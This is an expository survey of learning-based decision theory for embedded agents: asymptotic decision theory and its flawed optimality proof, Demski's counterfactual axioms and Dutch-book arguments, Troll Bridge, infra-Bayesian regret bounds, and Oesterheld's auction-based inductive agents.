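The agent starts with the first model, presses the button and gets a shock. This refutes the first model, but the next one predicts that the shocks are over. After a thousand shocks and a thousand refuted models, the model in which the shocks stop after exactly a thousand presses still predicts a reward. So the agent keeps pressing forever. If the list were finite, the agent would eventually run out of such models.

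A reader suggested borrowing from algorithms for infinitely many "bandits", which are slot machines with unknown payouts. These algorithms would penalize complicated models. For example, suppose a reward is worth 1, a shock 0 and leaving the button alone 0.5, and the agent subtracts 0.05 from a model's predicted value for every bit needed to write down the number of shocks. A number around a thousand takes ten bits, so the penalty reaches 0.5 after about a thousand shocks, and the agent stops pressing the button.

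The same penalty would make the agent give up even if the button really did give 5,000 shocks and then a reward every time. With a smaller penalty, the agent could discover this, but it would receive many more shocks in worlds where the reward never comes. Oesterheld and colleagues use optimism differently, by letting hypotheses bid for the right to choose the action.

ADT is also limited because it optimises each choice separately. Even with a longer list, it would have no natural way to plan a sequence of choices, which an agent in a general environment would need to do.

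### An error in the optimality proof

The original paper contained a theorem that, given an embedder, the optimising agent dominates every strategy on its list. Appel defines domination by long-run averages. Agent a dominates agent b on an embedder F if

limsup (1/n) · Σ (F_i(b) − F_i(a)) ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over days 1 to n. In other words, b may do better on some days, but its average lead can't stay above any fixed positive amount.

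Appel found that the proof was wrong. It assumed that an agent that mixes two strategies with the same expected payoff in the limit must end up behaving like either one. Suppose the agent chooses heads or tails and gets 1 for matching an opponent whose move probabilities always equal the agent's. "Always heads" and "always tails" both get 1, because the opponent makes the same move every time. The original agent mixes these equally good strategies half and half. The opponent then mixes too, and they match only half the time, for a payoff of 0.5.

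### The evil problem

Appel also gives a counterexample, adapted from a problem by a user called drnickbone, in which mixing isn't the agent's choice. An agent must take one of two boxes. A predictor forecasts which box opt(F) would take and puts $1,000 in the other. One of the boxes is shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10.

The original paper calls a problem fair if any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff. The evil problem meets this definition because the contents of the boxes don't depend on who opens them. But the predictor always leaves opt(F)'s chosen box empty, so opt(F) gets at most $10.

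The optimising agent can't escape by changing its habits. Let s be the probability that it takes the shiny box. The two strategies then have these expected payoffs:

always take the shiny box: 10 + 1,000 × (1 − s),

always take the plain box: 1,000 × s.

If s is low, the shiny box looks better and the agent takes it more often, while the plain box looks better if s is high. The boxes look equally good when 2,000s = 1,010, so s settles at 50.5%. Appel's post gives 50.25%, which would be correct if the shiny box were worth an extra $5.

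At 50.5%, either constant strategy gets $505 a day on average, while the optimising agent gets only about $5.05, from the days when it takes the shiny box. Its estimates for the two strategies are correct, and whichever box it takes, the deductive process can later confirm that the other contained $1,000. According to Appel, any decision theory that treats the environment as a function and plugs actions into it has this weakness.

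A reader agreed that the original proof contained an error but doubted that the evil problem applies to the original theory, which concerns the agent's behaviour in the limit as a parameter goes to 0. There may be no program that computes this limit, so the predictor might be unable to forecast it. The reader thought a similar theorem could still be true.

Appel proposed replacing "fair" with "regret-free". An embedder F is regret-free if, for every embedder G,

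liminf [E_n(F_n(opt(F))) − E_n(F_n(opt(G)))] ≥ 0.

A decision problem F is regret-free if an agent that optimises for F does not expect to do better in F by optimising for something else. The evil problem is not regret-free. If G rewards taking the plain box, opt(G) takes it every day and averages $505 in F, a hundred times as much as opt(F). If the predictor instead forecasts whichever agent is choosing, the problem becomes regret-free, because every agent then finds its own box empty and gets $10 or nothing.

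Appel didn't think this definition was good enough for general use. A regret-free environment can still single out some other decision theory for punishment. Making the definition relative to each agent doesn't help much, because an ordinary game could then count as unfair to a simple agent just because the agent plays it badly.

### The optimality conjecture

Appel conjectured that if every embedder on the list is regret-free, ADT dominates opt(F) on every embedder F that keeps passing the reality filter. If so, ADT would do at least as well as an agent that knew from the start which embedder to use.

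A betting argument supports part of the conjecture. Suppose T is the true embedder, G promises at least ε more than T, and the inductor is sure that ADT will act on G. A trader makes four trades:

- It sells a share of G_n(opt(G)) and buys a share of T_n(opt(G)). Since T is regret-free, the second share costs no more than T's own promise, so the trader is at least ε ahead.
- It buys a share of G_n(ADT) and sells a share of T_n(ADT). Both embedders pass the filter, so these two prices nearly cancel.

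ADT then does what opt(G) does. The shares in G cancel, the shares in T cancel, and the trader keeps ε. If this happened on infinitely many days, the trader would exploit the inductor, so ADT can't keep predictably trusting the same false promise.

The argument fails when several embedders are tied for the lead and the inductor can't predict which one ADT will use. This happens with the copy and delusion embedders in the game of chicken. When Appel first described the game, it wasn't clear whether both embedders were regret-free, but Appel suspected that they were and that the conjecture was false. Appel's October 2018 follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, accepted the game as a counterexample to the conjecture as stated.

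### Adding a second filter

The follow-up identifies a flaw in the delusion embedder, which predicts a payoff of 0.81 for going straight. On the days when ADT acts on that prediction, its opponent also goes straight and they crash, so the expected payoff from going straight on those days is 0. The 0.81 comes from putting an action into the embedder, as causal decision theory would, while the 0 comes from putting ADT itself into the embedder and conditioning on its choice, as evidential decision theory would.

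Appel adds a filter that rejects embedders in which these figures differ. An embedder F passes if

P_n(ADT uses F) · |E_n(F_n(opt(F))) − E_n(F_n(ADT) | ADT uses F)|

is close to 0. Without the probability at the front, a rich trader could hold down the conditional estimate for a good embedder and prevent the agent from ever trying it, as with the ten-dollar bill. With it, an embedder that ADT hardly ever uses passes automatically, and ADT can still give it a trial.

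For the delusion embedder, the quantity is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, so the embedder fails once the tolerance is below 0.081. After that, ADT can use it only on a small share of days that shrinks with the tolerance. Appel also makes the reality filter stricter by checking the expected payoff separately for each embedder that ADT might use and weighting each check by the probability that ADT chooses that embedder.

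With both filters, Appel claims a proof that ADT's average payoff doesn't fall short of opt(T)'s in the long run. It requires an embedder T on the list that meets four conditions:

- T passes the reality filter in the limit.
- T passes the new filter in the limit.
- The inductor's errors in predicting the real payoff average out to zero.
- Its errors in predicting the payoff of opt(T) in T also average out to zero.

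In outline, ADT acts only on embedders that promise at least as much as T. The new filter keeps each promise close to the payoff the embedder assigns to ADT when ADT acts on that embedder, and the reality filter keeps that assigned payoff close to the real one. So the real expected payoff is at least about as high as T's promise. If ADT kept using an embedder that clearly failed a filter, a trader could make unlimited profits by betting that the embedder would fail it.

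The condition about opt(T) could fail if the environment reports the relevant results so rarely that the inductor's errors come in clusters. The true embedder could also fail the reality filter. Its gap tends to 0 but must shrink faster than the tolerance, and Appel allows that it might shrink more slowly than any rate a program can calculate. Extending the proof to a growing list of embedders makes this problem worse, because the tolerance must then shrink faster than one divided by the number of embedders to keep many small errors from adding up.

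### What the repair costs

Demski warned that fixing ADT's behaviour in chicken might stop it from solving Agent Simulates Predictor, and the new filter does seem to have this effect if the list contains both the linked and the fixed-forecast embedders. When the predictor assigns one-boxing a probability of 99.9%, the linked embedder estimates that taking one box will pay $1,000,000. But the forecast doesn't depend on which embedder ADT uses that day, so ADT gets $999,000 on the days when it acts on this estimate. Once the tolerance is small enough for the filter to detect this difference, the filter reduces the linked embedder's score.

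ADT then takes both boxes more often, and the predictor's probability falls. This widens the gap between the payoff the linked embedder predicts and the payoff ADT gets by acting on that prediction. The fixed-forecast embedder has no such gap, so ADT comes to rely on it, takes both boxes nearly every day, and ends up with about $1,000 a round.

In a reply to the follow-up, Demski said he knew of no example in which the repaired theory does better than LIDT. LIDT's own expected payoffs for each action can serve as an embedder, and this embedder always passes both filters. Any other embedder that ADT uses regularly must agree with LIDT's estimate for the action it recommends, so the payoff it predicts for that action can't exceed LIDT's best estimate. The main remaining difference is that ADT also tries promising embedders it has rarely used.

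Demski also thought that the theorem compares ADT with the wrong agent. Doing as well as opt(T) is only worthwhile if opt(T) does well, and it does badly, for example, in Newcomb's problem with the agent's own inductor as the predictor. Suppose the payoff is 10p − 1 for taking one box and 10p for taking both, where p is the inductor's probability that the agent takes one box. Then opt(T) takes both boxes, so p falls towards 0, and an agent that matches opt(T) perfectly gets almost nothing. An agent that reliably took one box would bring p close to 1 and get about 9 a day.

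## Can beliefs about untaken actions be learned without forced exploration?

Asymptotic decision theory depends on a list of models that someone has to supply. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) proposes that a logical inductor could learn counterfactuals by itself, assigning probabilities to them as separate sentences. The agent would then try an unfamiliar action only when the information seemed valuable enough to justify it.

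Demski took the underlying idea from Eisenstat, who thought researchers were looking too hard for the objectively correct counterfactuals. Eisenstat wanted a theory of counterfactuals that works like probability theory, with a few rules that exclude incoherent beliefs and allow many others. The axioms of probability require the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1, for example, but how likely rain is has to be judged from the evidence.

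### One rule that ties counterfactuals to fact

Demski adds a new kind of sentence to the inductor's language, C(A | B), meaning "if B were true, A would be true". The inductor calculates a conditional price from the prices of other sentences, but C(A | B) has a price of its own. One axiom connects it to the facts:

C(A | B) and B → A.

If the agent would get $10 by taking the ten, and it takes the ten, then it gets $10. The agent can therefore refute a false claim about an action by taking that action. It can also be certain that it will take the five and still believe the ten would pay $10, because this belief doesn't require dividing by the probability of taking the ten.

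Demski describes two versions of the theory. The permissive version adds so few axioms that an agent may reasonably take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The restrictive version adds enough that the agent's counterfactual expectations come to match its conditional expectations as it learns. Demski favours the restrictive version, but develops the permissive one in detail because many people find it plausible.

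### Exploring when the information is worth it

The permissive agent always takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, including the value of what it might learn for later choices. It has no chicken rule and no exploration steps.

Suppose the agent has always taken the five, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the ten pays $10 and a 99% chance that it pays nothing. Trying the ten once costs $4.90 on average. If the ten does pay, the agent earns an extra $5 on every later day, so trying it gains an average of 5 cents for each later day. An agent that cares about more than 98 later days will try the ten.

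Now suppose that 1 percentage point of that 99% is the chance that the ten is a trap that ends all the agent's later earnings. The trap would cost it $5 a day, or 5 cents a day in expectation, which cancels the benefit. The agent then never tries the ten, however far ahead it looks, even if the ten is harmless and would double its income. If a rich trader in the inductor bets that the ten is a trap, the agent could stay in this position permanently.

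This caution keeps the agent away from the self-destruct button, which an agent with forced exploration eventually presses. But it also means that any theorem guaranteeing that the agent learns the best action must make some assumption about traps. Demski suggests two possible theorems. One would assume that there are no traps and that the inductor is nearly certain of this. The other, which is more ambitious, would show that a patient agent explores enough unless it believes in traps. Either theorem would also require that the agent receive good information about its payoffs, and the permissive version would probably need an environment without Newcomb-like problems. Demski leaves both theorems as open questions.

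### Betting against an agent whose expectations disagree

Demski argues for the restrictive version with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. An early form of the argument appears in Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), which uses the Death in Damascus problem. A man can stay in the city or run, and Death, a perfect predictor, is waiting wherever he goes. A causal agent that is equally likely to stay or run thinks each choice gives it a 50% chance of survival, because its choice doesn't change where Death is.

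A bookie lets the agent add a side bet to its choice. The bet costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. The agent values this at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and accepts. Right after the agent acts, the bookie offers it 0.5 in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent now expects to die, so it accepts this offer too. The two payouts of 3 cancel, so the agent loses 0.5 whether or not it survives.

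Appel replied with a version of the cosmic-ray problem. An agent can take the left road, worth 0, or the right road, worth −10, and being hit by a cosmic ray would cost it 1,000. It would take the right road only if a ray had hit it, so its conditional expectation for that road is −1,010, while its counterfactual expectation is −10. To exploit the difference in the same way, the bookie must get the agent to take the right road, for example by charging 1 for a bet that pays 12 if the agent goes right without being hit. But the right road and the bet are together worth 1, which gives the agent a good reason to go right. Going right then no longer suggests that a ray has hit it, so the two expectations stop differing before the bookie can profit.

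Demski answered by reversing the order of the trades. The bookie sells a bet before the decision and offers to buy it back as part of the decision, at stakes too small to affect which action looks best. The revised argument works for any action a that the agent might take, whenever its counterfactual expectation c(a) differs from its conditional expectation e(a).

Newcomb's problem provides an example. The transparent box holds $1, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, and reasons causally. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.5, so c(one box) is $5, while e(one box) is $10.

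1. Before the decision, the bookie offers a bet that pays the agent's winnings minus $5 if it takes one box, and nothing otherwise. By conditional expectation, this is worth 0.5 × (10 − 5) = $2.50. The agent buys it for $2.
2. During the decision, the bookie offers to buy the bet back for $1.
3. If the agent considers taking one box, it expects winnings of $5, so it thinks the bet is worth nothing. It prefers to sell.
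4. If it considers taking both boxes, the bet is void, and again it prefers to sell.

The agent sells in either case and loses $1. The bookie doesn't need to know anything the agent doesn't know, such as which action the agent will take. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) gave a related argument in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. In one scenario, a causal agent loses money on average from a single choice, and in another it falls for a Dutch book over time.

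### How a causal decision theorist can reply

Demski points out that the agent makes no new observation between the two offers. This responds to a possible objection that the agent has good reason to change its mind because it knows what it is doing by step 3. Even if it did learn something, it could foresee that it would want to sell regardless of what it learned, so it should never have paid $2.

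A better reply is that a causal agent already knows it will take both boxes, so it gives one-boxing a probability of zero and would pay nothing for the bet. Demski accepts that his argument doesn't cover actions with zero probability. The possible loss also shrinks as the action becomes less likely. If the agent takes one box on only 1% of days, the bet is worth about 10 cents at most.

A reader also doubted that forced exploration could supply the missing probability. Suppose the agent takes one box only on the 1% of days when it explores, so that c(one box) is 10 cents, and the bookie sells the corresponding bet for 4 cents and buys it back for 2. On ordinary days the agent takes both boxes, sells the bet and loses 2 cents. On an exploration day it can't choose to sell, so it keeps the bet and receives $9.90. The agent gains about 8 cents a day on average, so this isn't a Dutch book. Demski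 answered that decision theory should give good advice even to agents that don't always follow it, and on the exploration day causal decision theory would advise the agent to sell the bet for 2 cents when it is about to pay $9.90.

Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, mentions philosophers who hold that a deliberating agent should treat its own acts as evidentially independent of the past. Such an agent doesn't treat taking one box as evidence that the opaque box is full, so its conditional expectation for one box is also $5, and the bookie has no disagreement to exploit.

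The argument is strongest against logical inductors that are uncertain about their own choices, as they usually are. Even then, it shows only that the two kinds of expectation should agree. Demski doesn't conclude that the agent should calculate one from the other, because Troll Bridge gives him a reason to keep them separate.

### Crossing the bridge

The proof that stops the probabilistic agent from crossing uses the fact that a proof that crossing pays −10 would lower the agent's expected payoff from crossing. The agent could then cross only for a dumb reason, in which case the troll would destroy the bridge. Conditional expectations have to respond to a proof in this way, but counterfactuals that are separate from them don't.

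Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If PA proved that crossing yields −10, the agent's conditional expectation would fall, but the axiom about C(A | B) wouldn't force its counterfactual expectation to fall too. The agent could still cross, and it would get 10. A proof that crossing is bad therefore no longer makes crossing bad, so Löb's theorem can't be used to derive such a proof. Without that proof, the conditional expectation can stay at 10 as well. The two expectations would differ only if PA proved that crossing yields −10, which never happens, so no bookie can profit from the difference.

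A troll could instead destroy the bridge whenever the two expectations differed. Demski thinks this would make the problem uninteresting because nobody could cross safely. The troll would punish everyone who departs from evidential reasoning, and evidential reasoners don't cross.

A reader raised a more serious difficulty. If the agent does its counterfactual reasoning in some formal system X, a troll could destroy the bridge when X is inconsistent, and the original proof would then work inside X. Demski replied that his counterfactuals obey very few rules, so X would be too weak for the proof. But he agreed that a weak system might learn to reason much as PA does, and an unlucky distribution of wealth among the traders could make the agent vulnerable again. Separate counterfactuals therefore allow an agent to cross the bridge without guaranteeing that it will learn to.

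### Why bets on the other action may never settle

The permissive version has a different weakness, which Demski illustrates by repeating the same Newcomb problem. Let p be the inductor's probability that the agent takes one box. He compares two hypotheses about what each action would pay:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical causality | 10p | 10p + 1 |
| Logical causality | 10 | 1 |

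The predictor is perfect, so the agent always gets 10 when it takes one box and 1 when it takes both. Both hypotheses are nevertheless compatible with the axiom. Write C_a for the payoff that action a would bring. Its expectation splits into two parts:

E(C_a) = P(a) · E(U | a) + P(not a) · E(C_a | not a).

The axiom determines only the case in which the agent takes a. When the agent takes one box, the physical hypothesis implies that taking both would have paid 11, since the opaque box was full. When it takes both, taking one would have paid 0. Averaging over these days gives 10p for one box and 10p + 1 for both.

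If the physical hypothesis dominates the market, the agent normally takes both boxes. When traders can predict this, p is close to 0, and both hypotheses imply that taking both boxes pays about 1, so the agent's payoff can't be used to distinguish them.

Now suppose the value of exploring makes the two actions look almost equally good, so p is 0.5. The market prices one box at 5 and both boxes at 6. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys a share in the payoff of one box and sells a share in the payoff of both. If the agent takes one box, the trader gains 5 on the one-box share. But nobody observes what both boxes would have paid, so a share in that payoff is worth only what other traders will pay for it. Since the physical hypothesis dominates, the price of that share rises to 11.

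| Trader's result | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Bought one-box payoff at 5 | gains 5 | loses 5 |
| Sold both-box payoff at 6 | loses 5 | gains 5 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |
| Total if bets on the untaken action are refunded | gains 5 | gains 5 |

The trader is right every time about the action the agent takes, but makes no net profit. Demski expected that money bet on the untaken action would probably be lost permanently, and left open whether such traders lose overall or break even. At these prices they break even. The physical hypothesis can therefore keep control of the market, and the agent continues to take both boxes except when it experiments.

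This is unproven. A reader thought the price for the untaken action might stay where it was, in which case the logical trader would profit. Demski said he had tried and failed to show that the physical hypothesis would eventually lose.

Eisenstat once defended the agent's belief as reasonable. The belief is consistent with a world in which the predictor fills the box when the agent takes one box as an experiment, but would leave it empty if the agent took one box for the money. No experiment can rule out such a world. Demski objects that an agent should still be able to learn by experiment which of two bills is worth more, and the permissive version seems to obstruct this.

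### Two repairs

One possible repair is to add axioms until the logical hypothesis wins. These axioms would have to make counterfactual expectations approach conditional ones wherever the agent gets good feedback, without forcing the two to always be equal. In particular, a proof of "if B, then A" must not force the price of C(A | B) up to 1, or the Troll Bridge proof would work again. Demski doesn't give a set of axioms that does this.

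The most obvious axiom, which philosophers call Stalnaker's thesis, would be too strong. It would require the probability of C(A | B) always to equal the conditional probability of A given B. If this held even after learning whether A is true, C(A | B) would have probability 1 given A and 0 given not-A. Its overall probability would then be P(A), so supposing B would never change the probability of anything. Demski regards the thesis as dead in philosophy for this reason, and recognised that his own hope of treating counterfactuals as ordinary sentences might fail in the same way.

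The other repair is to refund bets on the action the agent doesn't take, as in the last row of the table. The logical trader would then gain 5 from the physical traders on every such day.

LIEDT's conditional contracts already give refunds, but traders build them from ordinary shares. Once there is a proof of "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes", a share in "the agent crosses and the bridge survives" is worthless, so the conditional price agrees with the proof. Demski instead wants a basic contract that traders can't take apart, whose price changes only when it settles. A trader who trusts the proof and bets on an explosion would lose money each time the agent crosses safely. This means giving up the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio, even where the ratio is well defined. Demski later sketched such a contract in the comments, but thought it sounded like "a huge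 hack".

Another problem with the refunds is that every bet on an action lapses if the agent never takes it, so Demski thinks this repair probably still needs the chicken rule. For an agent that uses probabilities, that rule is a kind of forced exploration, which the proposal was meant to avoid. He doesn't think the rule would bring back the Troll Bridge proof, since the agent might have crossed because its contracts favoured crossing.

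Demski called the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled" if the mathematics worked out. But he did not construct the axioms or a complete version of the new contracts, and he proved no learning theorem for either. A reader later reported having a fairly simple theory that crosses the bridge and cooperates with itself in the prisoner's dilemma. Its answer to Newcomb's problem depended on how one formalises it, and the theory had no account of learning.

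### Learning from partial models

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on theories of learning, replied to Demski using infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for each action instead of a single one. The agent judges an action by its worst expected payoff over that set, and tries to do at least as well in the long run as any true hypothesis guarantees.

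Kosoy explained part of the motive in an interview on the AXRP podcast (2021). An agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains the agent itself, so none of its detailed hypotheses will be exactly right. A set of distributions can still be right about some features of the world and leave the rest open.

In reply to Demski, Kosoy argued that something like the absence of traps is clearly enough for learning. If time divides into separate episodes and there are finitely many hypotheses, the agent can treat each hypothesis as an arm in a bandit problem, acting on it for an episode and observing the reward.

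Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, develop a much more general theory. A model M guarantees some best payoff v(M) per round, the highest worst-case expectation of any action. The agent's regret against M after T rounds is

T · v(M) − (the agent's expected total payoff),

taken in the worst environment that fits M. If regret grows no faster than T^q for some q below 1, the agent's average shortfall tends to zero.

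Demski's two hypotheses can both be true in this framework. The physical hypothesis becomes a model in which one box pays 0 or 10 and both boxes pay 1 or 11, with unknown probabilities. The agent can guarantee only 1 under this model, by taking both boxes, and 10 under the logical model, by taking one. A perfect predictor satisfies both models, so an agent with low regret against each must average almost 10. This requires taking one box nearly every day, which the agent can do without first refuting the physical model. But if the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities and can't foresee its actual choice, the logical model is false. An agent with only these two models could then take both boxes forever and still meet the remaining guarantee of 1.

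Appel and Kosoy's method also specifies precisely when to explore. At each step, the agent compares its current forecast with the models and chooses action probabilities that limit its regret against models close to that forecast. It can accept more regret against a model if the same actions would soon reveal that the model and the forecast differ. Appel and Kosoy measure how hard this trade-off is for a given class of models, and show that this measure determines whether the agent can achieve regret of the form T^q, assuming it can make good enough forecasts.

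The forecasts come from a prediction market partly inspired by logical induction. Each model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the market's forecasts keep violating it. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, which means a bettor that holds all the wealth can't profit further. The bets concern only the outcome of the action the agent takes, so the market avoids the problem Demski found with untaken actions.

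Another bettor, a pessimistic one, guards against excessive optimism by profiting when the market's forecasts are too high. For example, if a true model guarantees at least 0.7 from an action that actually yields 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the model but still too high. With 99% probability, these errors total at most about 4.7 × √T over T rounds, which is less than 0.05 per round after 10,000 rounds. The theorems about logical inductors give no comparable figure.

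These results still exclude traps, because each model allows the same set of outcomes in every round, whatever the agent did before. The method also isn't computationally efficient. The paper works out two applications, a kind of bandit problem and episodic reinforcement learning.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* models predictors more directly, by including the policy that the predictor expects and treating any other action by the agent as a logical contradiction. A contradictory history has no probability and adds nothing to the agent's expected loss. In Newcomb's problem and XOR Blackmail, a wrong prediction is therefore never worse for the agent than a correct one, so the agent can judge each policy as if the predictor had foreseen it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with this model takes one box. In XOR Blackmail, with a 1% chance of $1,000,000 in termite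 damage and a demand for $1,000, paying costs an average of $10,990 a round and refusing costs $10,000, so the agent refuses. Neither LIEDT nor LICDT could both take one box and refuse to pay. The post shows that, in these two problems, an agent with the right model among its hypotheses must learn to act on it to keep its regret low.

The model rules out a wrong prediction only if the agent has a chance to contradict it. In Transparent Newcomb, a predictor that wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes leaves the large one empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't prove the predictor wrong, and the agent's worst case can include this mistake.

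Troll Bridge remains less clear. Demski told Kosoy that he had no example of a decision problem where an infra-Bayesian agent fails because it lacks logical reasoning. Such an agent might cross because it eventually discards any hypothesis that performs badly there. Demski thought this could solve the problem in practice without showing how an agent that does reason logically should think about the bridge. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, the logic of provability, but didn't know what the result would be.

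## Can competing hypotheses bid for the right to choose the action?

In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues proposed a theory of learning in which the agent never has to estimate the payoff of an action it doesn't take. Each day, every hypothesis in the agent's collection recommends an action and promises a payoff for it. The agent learns to follow the hypotheses whose recommended actions deliver the promised payoffs. No hypothesis has to predict anything about the actions it doesn't recommend, so the theory has no bets that fail to settle. An agent that meets the theory's standard is called a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

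Each day the agent faces a finite set of options, which may change from day to day. It picks one and sees only that option's payoff, a number between 0 and 1. It is myopic, meaning it tries to maximise today's payoff and ignores later consequences. Its designer chooses the class of hypotheses, which might contain every program of up to 8 megabytes, or every method that needs at most about n² steps on day n.

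### Two conditions on an agent

On day n, the agent takes an action A_n, receives the payoff U_n, and also has to state an estimate e_n of that payoff in advance. A hypothesis h promises h_n, and it outpromises the agent if h_n is greater than e_n. A BRIA meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** The average of e_n − U_n over the first N days has no positive limit: for any ε > 0, it is below ε from some day on.
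- **Coverage.** For each hypothesis h in the class, either h outpromises the agent on only finitely many days, or the agent has tested h and found it wanting. A test is a day on which the agent takes the action that h recommends. The record of h after N days is the sum of U_n − h_n over its tests so far, and this record must tend to minus infinity along the days on which h outpromises the agent.

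Neither condition achieves much alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it does, and one that always estimates 1 covers every hypothesis, because no promise can exceed 1.

Together these conditions rule out the agent that always takes the five-dollar bill. Suppose the five pays 0.5, the ten pays 1, and the agent estimates 0.5 every day. The hypothesis "take the ten, which will pay at least 0.9" promises more than this every day, but the agent never tests it, so its record stays at 0 and the agent fails the coverage condition. Testing the hypothesis wouldn't justify rejecting it either, because each test would add 0.1 to its record. The agent can comply only by raising its own estimate to at least 0.9 on all but finitely many days. Since it mustn't overestimate, it must then earn at least 0.9 on average, which requires taking the ten on at least 80% of days. A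 hypothesis that promises 0.99 raises this minimum to 98%, and promises closer to 1 raise it towards 100%.

Oesterheld and colleagues explain that comparing hypotheses by the average payoff each earned when the agent followed it can favor the worse one. Suppose the agent chooses a number each day and receives that number as its payoff. On poor days it can choose 0.2 or 0.4, and on rich days 0.6 or 0.9. One hypothesis always recommends the highest number, and another recommends 0.6 whenever it is available. If the agent happens to test the first only on poor days and the second only on rich days, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse hypothesis looks better. Promises remove this bias because each hypothesis has to meet its own promise for that day. The first can promise 0.4 on poor days and 0.9 on rich ones, keep both promises, and promise more than the second can deliver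 whenever the two recommend different numbers.

### The auction

A simple auction produces an agent that meets both conditions. Each hypothesis has a balance of play money, and every day goes as follows:

1. Each hypothesis bids the payoff it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller.
2. The agent takes the action that the highest bidder recommends, and adopts the winning bid as its estimate.
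3. The winner pays its bid and receives the day's payoff.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

Suppose there are three hypotheses about the two bills, each with a balance of 1.4. The first recommends the five and promises 0.5. The second, which is too optimistic, recommends the five and promises 1. The third recommends the ten and promises 0.8. Leaving out the allowance, the first three days look like this:

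| Day | Bid: five, promising 0.5 | Bid: five, promising 1 | Bid: ten, promising 0.8 | Payoff | Winner's new balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 (wins) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 (wins) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 (wins) | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The optimistic hypothesis wins twice and loses 0.9 in total. By the third day it can't afford to outbid the hypothesis that recommends the ten. That hypothesis makes a profit of 0.2 each time it wins. A larger class would also include hypotheses that promise 0.9 or 0.99 for the ten. Oesterheld said on AXRP that this kind of competition removes the profit margin, until the winner bids exactly what the action pays and just breaks even.

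The auction satisfies the first condition because of how the accounts work. Whenever the agent overestimates, the winning hypothesis loses the amount of the overestimate. No balance can fall below zero, so the total overestimate cannot exceed the total allowance. The allowance shrinks over time, and its daily average tends to zero.

The allowance must still add up to infinity for each hypothesis, which ensures the second condition. A hypothesis can promise more than the agent does only if its balance is too small to back its promise. If this keeps happening despite the unlimited allowance, the hypothesis must have lost an unlimited amount in tests.

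### What exploration costs

A rich trader could keep a logical inductor's estimate for the ten near zero forever, because bets on the ten lapsed whenever the agent took the five. In the auction, a hypothesis can't lower another's bid. It can only outbid the other hypothesis, and it must then pay its own bid. Suppose a hypothesis with a balance of 1,000 bids 0.81 every day to make the agent take the five. It receives 0.5 each time and so loses 0.31 a day, which uses up its money after about 3,200 days.

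Because of the allowance, exploration never stops. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, as one example, paying hypothesis number i an allowance of 1/(n·i²) on day n. The optimistic hypothesis in the example above is second on the list, so it receives 1/(4n). Each time it wins, it pays just over 0.8 and gets back 0.5, so it has to save about 0.3 from its allowance before it can win again. Losing an auction costs it nothing. Each win therefore comes about 3.3 times as late as the one before, and the hypothesis wins about ten more times in the first million days. An agent with a fixed exploration rate of 1% would take the five on about 5,000 of those days.

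Rare exploration can also make learning extremely slow. Suppose the only hypothesis that recommends the ten is tenth on the list and starts with no money, while another bids 0.5 for the five. With this allowance, the tenth hypothesis needs more than 10²¹ days to save 0.5. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also meets the requirements and reduces the wait to about 660 days, but it gives bad hypotheses more money to waste. After 10,000 days, the agent's average overestimate is guaranteed to be at most about 0.033, compared with 0.0016 under the first allowance. Oesterheld described this trade-off on AXRP as a balance between funding the right hypothesis early and not funding too much nonsense.

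The theory offers no protection against irreversible mistakes. If the class contains "press the self-destruct button, which will pay 1", and the agent's estimate keeps falling below 1, the coverage condition requires the agent to press the button again and again. Oesterheld acknowledged in the AXRP interview that such an agent will make a disastrous decision "every once in a while". The theory also can't represent the full loss, because it counts only that day's payoff. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a blue box gives a high payoff today but leads to low payoffs for the next thousand days, and under the theory the agent should still take it.

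### What a BRIA is guaranteed to earn

The main theorems give minimum average payoffs for every BRIA, whether or not it uses the auction. They require the hypothesis class to contain every hypothesis computable within some time limit.

The first theorem concerns guaranteed payoffs. Suppose that on each day n, an efficient method can find both an option and a number L_n such that the option pays at least L_n whenever the agent takes it. Then in the long run, the agent's average payoff is at least the average of L_n. The proof is the argument about the ten-dollar bill. A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L_n never breaks a promise, so the agent can't keep rejecting it.

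Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to a problem that a logically omniscient agent cannot solve. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice would always want to switch, so no deterministic agent can both know the value of every option and choose the best. A BRIA learns to take the 0.5 nearly every day, because the second option pays 0 whenever the BRIA tries it, and any hypothesis that promises more loses money.

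The second theorem covers payoffs that only look random. Suppose the agent can either take a fixed sum or receive the binary digit of π in position 2ⁿ. If nobody can predict these digits with the available computing time, the agent should value the digit at 0.5. A hypothesis that promises 0.49 for the digit gains about 0.01 per test on average, so the agent can't reject it forever. The agent therefore learns to take the digit when the fixed sum is below 0.5 and the fixed sum when it is above 0.5.

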